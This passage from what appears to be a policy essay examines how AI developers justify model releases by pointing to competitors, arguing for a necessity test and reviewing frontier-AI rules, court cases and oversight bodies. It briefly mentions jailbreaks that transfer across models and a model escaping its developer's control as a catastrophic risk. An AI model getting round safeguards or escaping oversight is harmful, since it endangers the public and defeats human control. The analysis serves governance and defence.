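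These conditions prevent OpenAI from acting on a rumour, and the public acknowledgement gives critics something to challenge. But staying ahead of one careless competitor may require only weak safeguards. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8 and a competitor releases a similar model at 2. OpenAI could then drop to 3, and so could any other company with the same rule. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but if attackers can already use the competitor's model, each company can argue that weakening its own safeguards adds little risk.

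Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what the others do, but the framework has no procedure like OpenAI's for deciding when a competitor's behaviour justifies weaker safeguards.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is stricter. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A developer must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may go ahead only if the risks from its own model are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model, or keep it off the market. The Code has no equivalent of OpenAI's clause. It does let a developer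 test less by comparing its model with an existing one, but only if the existing model's risks are acceptable and the developer knows that model well, which will usually mean one of its own.

The Code is therefore the closest of these texts to Anthropic's position in 2023. Its weakness is that each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer might try to include its competitors' behaviour in them, though it would have to defend this to the EU's AI Office. None of the four texts includes a necessity test, because a developer that meets a text's conditions never has to choose the safest form of release that would work.

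### Testing the argument

The argument for releasing a model because of competitors has four steps:

1. Competitors will release similar models whatever this developer does.
2. Those models will be about as dangerous as this one.
3. This release will therefore add little risk.
4. It will bring real benefits.

The prediction that competitors will release anyway is often right, but the timing matters. OpenAI launched its preview of GPT-5.6, whose abilities were reportedly similar, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Limiting Mythos Preview to vetted organisations still helped, because defenders could start repairs before attackers had a similar tool.

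The words "whatever this developer does" are harder to defend. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* summarises Anthropic's own account of how it speeds up other developers. Some train their models on Claude's answers (distillation), and some use Claude in their research. Anthropic's discoveries also spread, and its success attracts investment to the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

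A proper estimate of a release's marginal risk has to include the harm it causes by making a competitor more likely to release. Suppose a competitor's model would cause 50 units of expected harm if released, and the developer's own release raises the chance of that from 70% to 90%. The developer's release then adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 units of expected harm through the competitor. If it also adds 3 units directly, its marginal risk is 13. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". On a strict reading, that phrase excludes any risk that Anthropic's own release helps to bring about.

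A developer can test whether competitors' existing models are as dangerous as its own. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models in June was good evidence about the software flaws it covered, but it would not have been for virology, because two models can be equal in one field and far apart in another.

A comparison with a competitor's model must also cover each model's safeguards and form of release. Most criminals cannot use a competitor's model that is restricted to 100 approved companies, so its existence does not justify making a similar model public. Predictions about unreleased models are an even weaker justification, since developers know little about one another's unfinished work.

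A competitor's model usually reduces the marginal benefit of a release as well as the marginal harm, because if a criminal can use that model instead, a hospital usually can too. Suppose a model would bring 50 units of benefit and 80 of harm if it were the only one available, but a similar model is already on the market, so releasing this one adds only 5 units of benefit and 8 of harm. A developer that compares the full benefit of 50 with the marginal harm of 8 will release the model. If it used marginal figures for both, it would compare 5 with 8 and withhold the model.

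Anthropic's case for continuing is open to this objection. Mowshowitz's list of the benefits in its August report includes Project Glasswing, support for state safety laws, research on how models behave, and publishing information about risks. Most of these come from Anthropic being among the leading companies. They could justify the company's existence without justifying the public release of any particular model.

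### If every developer reasons this way

The third step assumes that an attacker who already has several models gains little from one more. But each additional model may give the attacker another chance to find a weak safeguard. Suppose four developers each have a model, and a determined attacker has a 20% chance of getting dangerous help from each one. If the safeguards fail independently, the attacker's chance of getting help from at least one of n models is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The table shows what one more release adds.

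| Other developers that release | Attacker's chance before this release | Chance after it | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 20% | 36% | 16 |
| 2 | 36% | 48.8% | 12.8 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 59% | 10.2 |

Suppose also that each release brings the public a benefit large enough to offset 12 percentage points of this risk. A developer that expects the other three to release should also release, because its own release would add only 10.2 points of risk. All four can reason this way, and each can truthfully report that its benefits exceed its marginal risk. Together, the four releases produce benefits worth 48 points and a risk of 59, so the public would have been better off with no releases.

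This is a collective action problem, in which choices that are reasonable for each developer produce a result that is bad for everyone. It arises here even though the developers care only about the public. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a similar case in 1975. A hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice what any single bandit took, but the villagers all go hungry.

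In this example, a developer that expects the other three to hold back should hold back too, because releasing would then add 20 points of risk for 12 of benefit. Reliable promises could therefore be enough to keep all four from releasing, and Anthropic's second scenario is a promise of this kind. But if a release also brings the developer profits that it values at 10 points, the benefit rises to 22 and the developer will release even if nobody else does, so promises would need some form of enforcement.

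The added risk also depends on whether the models' safeguards fail independently. If the same jailbreak worked on all four models, the fourth would add almost no risk, and the third step of the argument would be correct. A developer that relies on that step should therefore test whether attacks on its competitors' models also work on its own model.

### Low marginal risk does not rule out a safer option

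Suppose all four steps are correct for a particular model. In the earlier example of repairing software flaws, vetted access to a new model had an expected harm of 5 and public release 40. If a competitor has already released a similar model, those figures might fall to 1 and 4. Both might be acceptable under a limit on marginal risk, but public release has four times the expected harm of vetted access. Since vetted access leads to almost as many repairs (900 compared with 950), public release still fails a necessity test with a 10% tolerance.

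Competitors' models change the result only if they remove the difference between the options. For example, if somebody had already published the weights of an equally capable model, restricting this developer's model to vetted users might protect nobody. But the hospitals could use the published model too, so they would have less need for a new one. The more similar the competitor's model is, the less risk the release adds and the less anybody needs it.

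A release can also reduce total risk by drawing people away from a more dangerous model. This could reduce harms to ordinary users. If a careful company's chatbot handles a suicidal user better than a careless company's does, every user who switches is safer. The approach works badly against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. A safe new model would attract the careless company's honest customers but not the people who want to misuse its model.

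The claim that holding back makes matters worse resembles a 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Many people think George should accept, but Williams thought this view overlooked how much George's own commitments matter. An AI developer has more options than George, who can only take the job or refuse it. The developer can continue its research, keep a model internal or give it to vetted users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to vetted users and uses its "Model 2" only internally.

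So the danger of falling behind is mainly a reason not to stop development. To justify public release on these grounds, a developer would have to show that it could not stay at the frontier without the revenue from release. This could be true over several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to computing power. But it had about $131 billion on hand, which suggests that it could afford to keep one model in vetted access for another three months.

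### The dispute over version 3

Holden Karnofsky, who described the deployment problem in 2022, later led the work on version 3 at Anthropic. According to Williams and Freund's summary of his defence, he acknowledged that moving away from an implied promise to pause was the biggest change, but argued that some of the old requirements were unrealistic for one company. Meeting the existing security standard had already taken great effort, and he thought no one could currently reach the highest level, which was meant to stop the most capable states. He also did not expect sufficient regulation.

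The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Some evidence supports this part of the defence. In February 2026, two weeks before the policy changed, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, although it found the possibility "increasingly difficult" to rule out. In November, under the new policy, it declared a threshold met on the basis of expected future models. This was a bold admission, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it only plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner.

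The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's models had improved a great deal by November and companies have legal reasons to be frank with investors. The admission also attracted less attention than a pause would have. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Williams and Freund had predicted something like this in their main objection. They argued that a pause would have credibly signaled serious danger, but that a report that concludes risk is unacceptably high and still defends deployment would not cause the same reaction.

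Williams and Freund also objected that many readers had taken the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them, so some people now trust its promises less. They added that other companies might weaken their own policies without adding any new reports, and that Anthropic could have kept more unconditional promises, such as requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability level. Even so, they ended up mildly in favour of the change, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep.

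Mowshowitz is less forgiving about broken commitments. Companies were originally supposed to agree in advance to take a certain action if a certain thing happened. He now expects leading companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants them to accept some real sacrifices instead. Anthropic rewrote its research threshold in April and again in July. Its reasons were sensible, since the idea is hard to define, but a company that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it has not committed itself to much. Mowshowitz wrote "They would think that" about Anthropic's conclusion that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test.

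Karnofsky is right that a promise to pause regardless of competitors might have failed when it mattered, or made Anthropic less candid. But this is a reason to replace the promise with one that Anthropic could keep, and that replacement could have been stronger than the one it made. For instance, Anthropic could have promised not to release any model with unacceptable absolute risk to the public until it had tried vetted access. This would not have required it to stop research or give up all revenue from the model.

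It is also uncertain how much a pause would help competitors. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI stopped its training runs for two weeks after the July break-in, and notes drily that the United States did not lose to China. A two-week pause is weak evidence about the effects of a six-month one, but it does suggest that a leading developer can stop briefly to fix a problem without losing its position.

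Williams and Freund also argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push much harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more. In November Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's October filing that the company will not slow frontier development by itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he also judged that Anthropic's draft AI bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

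A law that bound every American developer would make the first step of the argument much less convincing in the United States, because a developer could no longer assume that its American competitors would release their models regardless of what it did. The law would not bind Chinese developers, some of which publish their models' weights. An American developer could still point to those models, but it would have to show that they were as dangerous as its own and explain why vetted access would not be enough.

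## Who would apply the test, and whether developers could

Such a law would also have to settle who judges the developer's explanation. Under existing necessity tests, the judge is normally someone other than the person who wants to act. A police force that claims to need a surveillance system may have to convince a court. A researcher needs an ethics committee's approval, and a doctor who wants to give a patient an unapproved drug needs the FDA's, though it allows about 98% of requests. AI developers mostly judge their own claims, although Anthropic's board and Trust must approve some of its risk reports.

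Necessity tests have already been applied in some cases to technology and inside a company. Courts have reviewed police use of facial recognition, the EU's AI Act includes a necessity test for it, and Meta has set up an outside board that applies one to the company's decisions.

### Police facial recognition in court

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions at public events. Software compared faces in the crowd with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and deleted the image if it found no match. The software may have scanned 500,000 faces in all. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, sued. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020) explains that the judges unanimously found the scheme unlawful because it left officers too much discretion over whom to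 put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. But they held that the two uses Bridges complained of were proportionate, since the benefits were potentially great and the effect on him was minor.

The full judgment, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), sets out the four steps from the *Bank Mellat* case and records that Bridges' lawyer made no argument about the necessity step on appeal. The court therefore considered only the balance and did not decide whether a milder measure would have worked. If a court examines alternatives only when an opponent raises them, it may never examine them, which is a good reason to make the developer list them.

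Bridges' lawyer argued that the court should count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that a negligible impact does not become weightier because it falls on many people, though they accepted that a challenge to a general policy might be different. Their reasoning may be reasonable for an image that software deletes almost at once, but it would be a bad way to judge the release of an AI model. If a release gave each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, each person's risk would be negligible, but the expected number of deaths would be 100.

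The police also lost because they had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although there was no clear evidence that it was. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the police from checking.

The necessity argument succeeded at the European Court of Human Rights in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a cardboard figure of a protester holding a banner. Police found pictures of him online, identified him within two days and arrested him in the underground several days later. His offence was failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration. The court held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and that there was no "pressing social need" to use it against a peaceful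 protester. It found violations of his rights to private life and free expression and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

The judges found the offence too trivial to justify facial recognition. Here too, they did not compare it with other ways of finding the person, so their reasoning was closer to balancing than to a search for alternatives.

Glukhin also had trouble proving that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The government did not answer the court's question about this, and the court accepted his account, partly because nobody had offered another explanation for how quickly the police found him. An AI regulator could similarly assume that a developer had not considered alternatives to a release if the developer kept no record of them.

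Bridges got his final judgment more than two and a half years after the first scan, and Glukhin waited nearly four years for his. A developer would have replaced a model several times by then.

### Permission in advance under Article 5

Article 5 of the EU AI Act requires permission beforehand. Since February 2025 it has banned police from identifying people in public places by live facial recognition or similar methods, except where this is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

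- searching for missing people or for specific victims of crimes such as abduction;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes.

A member state must also have passed a law that allows such use. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and consider how much harm would probably result if they did not use it. A judge or an independent authority must then authorise each use, based on objective evidence, and limit it to the time, place and people strictly necessary. In an emergency the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data.

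This makes deployment conditional on a necessity test, and the police have to show that they meet it. A similar procedure could work for vetted access to an AI model, because an authority could approve named users for a stated purpose and period. It would be much harder to apply to a public release, which has no single purpose and no limit on who uses the model. The emergency rule would also be unsafe for publishing weights, since nobody could delete all the copies if the judge refused approval a day later.

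### Meta's Oversight Board

A private company can evidently agree to have outsiders apply a test designed for governments, as Meta has done with its Oversight Board. The Board, which began work in 2020, reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Its members include academics, journalists and civil society figures, and Meta funds it. Under the test described in the Board's *Reasonable, Proportionate and Effective* (2025), a restriction on speech must follow a clear rule, have a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The test comes from the same UN treaty that the Siracusa Principles interpret. The Board accepts that the treaty does not bind Meta as it binds states, but notes that Meta has committed to respecting human rights.

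Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. In 2023 the Board issued 53 decisions and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them. The Board picks its cases, so this rate doesn't show how often Meta is wrong overall. Some of the rulings are summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta has already reversed its original decision.

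The Oversight Board's recommendations about Meta's rules do not bind the company. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 300 recommendations since January 2021 and reports that Meta has implemented or made progress on 74% of them. The Board requires Meta to prove that it has implemented a recommendation, but "progress" can mean a long wait. Of the 89 recommendations in Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025, 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term and two would get no further updates. The appendix probably leaves out recommendations that Meta completed earlier, so Meta's overall record is likely to be better.

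The Board had much less influence over Meta's most important decision. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and stopped proactively scanning for less severe violations. The Board rebuked the company in April and made 17 recommendations, but it could not reverse the change (The Star, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). A similar board for an AI developer would achieve little if it could rule on one hospital's access but the company could still rewrite its release policy. The board would need the power to refuse each wider form of release beforehand, because a developer can't recall published weights the way Meta can restore a wrongly removed post.

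The Board's test also protects people from restrictions rather than from risk. In July 2026 the Board examined AI models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and found that they refused to criticise repressive governments more than twice as often as they refused to criticise more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). The work is useful, but a board that heard only complaints about refusals would keep pushing developers to loosen their safeguards. A board that judged releases would also have to represent the people a release endangers.

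### What a developer would have to document

Whoever applies the test needs a written case to judge. The table shows what a developer might file for the earlier example of repairing hospital software, and what leading developers currently publish.

| Item | In the hospital example | What leading developers publish now |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Maintainers repair 850 serious flaws by 31 March | General benefits, usually without a target or date |
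| Comparators | An older model, vetted access, a scanning service, more engineers, waiting | Older models and competitors' models, but rarely narrower forms of release |
| Evidence for each comparator | Repairs achieved by each option on the same code | Test scores for models, and very little about engineers or waiting |
| Residual risk | Expected harm from each option with its safeguards | A judgement such as "low", for the release they have chosen |
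| Conditions | Who may use the model, what the developer logs, what would halt access | Safeguards and access rules |
| Expiry date | 90 days, unless somebody renews the permission | None for a public release |
| Person who can refuse | A named official outside the company | Executives, and sometimes the company's board |

Existing reports are strongest on residual risk and conditions, which is also what legislators have asked for. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that laws and bills in several places repeatedly require developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess risks. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would also require a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions. These documents all describe the release the developer has already chosen. No leading developer appears to publish an estimate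 of what each safer option would achieve and how much harm it would risk, which is the information a necessity test mainly depends on. Nor does any appear to publish a date on which permission for a public release would end.

The cost of such a filing would be small for the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties apply to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If comparing the options cost $10 million, that would be about 0.3% of a year's spending. The same sum could strain a small company, so a regulator should require a full filing only for models that might cause very serious harm.

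Delay would be a greater burden than paperwork. But a developer can collect most of the evidence while vetted users work with the model, and it can reuse comparisons from one version to the next. The regulator could then have 30 days to decide on wider access. The long delays in European chemicals law suggest that a deadline achieves little unless the regulator has enough staff to meet it.

Trade secrets are a manageable problem, because the comparison requires results rather than training methods. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the public version of an audit, but it would have to describe and justify what it removed. The auditor and the government could see everything. A regulator should not let a developer redact the comparison itself, because outsiders then could not check whether a safer option had performed nearly as well.

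Commercial interest is harder to deal with because the developer chooses the aim and runs the tests. It can make the older model look bad by giving it fewer attempts or worse tools. It may also avoid recording a safer option it rejected, for fear that someone harmed by the release will use the record in court. An outside tester should therefore be able to add options and repeat the comparison.

### Where American rules put the burden of proof

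The executive order of 2 June 2026 does not require anyone to prove anything. In early May the White House was considering options ranging from a formal review of new models to giving the government early access but no power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* reports that Trump declined to sign one version on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead.

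Under the final order, developers may work with the government to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and may give the government and selected partners early access to it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) reports that agencies had until 1 August to design the process. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House then shared an outline with a handful of companies but did not publish the details, and that more than two dozen advocates wrote to demand them. Until the government publishes the details, outsiders cannot tell what a good result would show.

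California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* summarises their main requirements as safety frameworks, transparency reports, reports of safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Under these laws, a developer doesn't need a state's approval to release a model. To punish a developer, a state has to prove that the developer violated one of these requirements, and an inconclusive safety test is not a violation.

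Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor to assess whether they keep risk at an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a weapon built with a model's help, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

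This standard includes balancing but not necessity. In the earlier example, public release led to 950 repairs with an expected harm of 40, and vetted access led to 900 repairs with a harm of 5. If each repair is worth 0.1 units, public release passes because its benefits of 95 exceed its harm. But its net benefit is 55, compared with 85 for vetted access, and the bill would not require anyone to make that comparison.

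Under the bill, a developer could not excuse its model's dangerous answers by pointing out that a competitor's model gives them too. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public, but only if people can find it somewhere other than in an AI model of this kind. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar rule.

If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would require only a preliminary finding and could last up to 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and a court could overturn a final order only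 if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The secretary must also lift an order to the extent that the remaining use would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk. This works somewhat like a least restrictive alternative rule, because the secretary would have to narrow a ban on everyone once a ban on some users was enough. Each order must state what would end it, which Commerce did not do publicly when it shut down Anthropic's models in June. But the bill does not require a developer to narrow its release when a narrower one would be enough.

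**Anthropic's draft bill.** Quartz (2026) reported that on 10 June Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block or delay dangerous models. Two days later the government used export controls against the company. By July Anthropic was objecting to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to halt models, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

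Under the draft, Commerce could block a model only by petitioning a federal court. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Commerce would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

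Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after what happened in June, because a court would probably have demanded more evidence than Commerce made public. But the draft would do much more than prevent arbitrary bans. An unvalidated model would usually stay on the market, because a lack of evidence that it is safe does not prove that disaster is imminent. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on security and on models that automate AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

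| Rule | Who must prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Nobody has to prove anything | The developer decides |
| State laws | The state, that the developer broke a duty such as reporting | The release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | A provisional order may stop the release for up to 45 days |
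| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce, that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, to a court that does not defer to it | The release goes ahead |
| Least dangerous alternative rule | The developer, that no safer option would achieve its aim | The developer keeps to a safer option |

Sexton (2026) notes in *Check Before Launch* that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the draft before it requires anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it. He proposes mandatory vetting, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first.

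### Boards, auditors, agencies and courts

A company's board can decide quickly and see everything, including secrets, but it also has the strongest reason to approve a release. According to ARI, all three leading developers have abandoned or sidestepped their own safety promises within the past two years. A board is best suited to early decisions about internal use, which outsiders may not hear about in time.

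Outside auditors are more independent, but the developer usually pays them. Under Anthropic's draft, auditors could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to be licensed and to prove their independence. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the developer would still choose its auditor. It would be better for the government to assign auditors and collect the fee, or at least to make developers disclose any earlier refusal by another auditor, as companies must disclose earlier refusals in emergency medical research.

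An auditor could measure how many flaws maintainers repair with each option. But even a perfectly independent auditor would have no special authority to decide whether 50 more repairs justify exposing strangers to 35 more units of harm.

A government agency does have that kind of authority, because voters can hold the government responsible for its choices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, already tests models under voluntary agreements with developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An agency can also use classified information more easily than a private auditor can. But Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget far too small and supports at least $100 million a year. He also warns that a president could use control over releases to reward or punish companies. The FRONTIER Act only partly guards against this, because the commerce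 secretary must consult a specialist official but does not need that official's agreement.

Courts are the most independent of the four, but they are slow, and judges know little about the technology. No court had ruled on Legion's lawsuit over the June ban when Commerce lifted the restrictions. Judges are better at checking whether an agency followed its rules and gave good reasons than at choosing between forms of release.

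The most workable arrangement would have the developer file its comparison, an assigned auditor check the facts, and an agency decide within a fixed period, with quick review by a court. The agency could refuse wider access because the developer's evidence was inadequate, without having to prove the model was dangerous. Congress could add this arrangement to the FRONTIER Act for the largest developers. The provision would be a licensing scheme, however, so it would need the clear standards and prompt decisions that American courts may require of one.

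A developer could do much of this without a law. While vetted users were trying a new model, the developer could publish its aim and its comparison with safer options, and give an outside panel the power to refuse a public release. It might lose customers to a competitor that did not wait, but the loss would be smallest if it was running a vetted programme anyway, as Anthropic was for two months before it released Fable 5.
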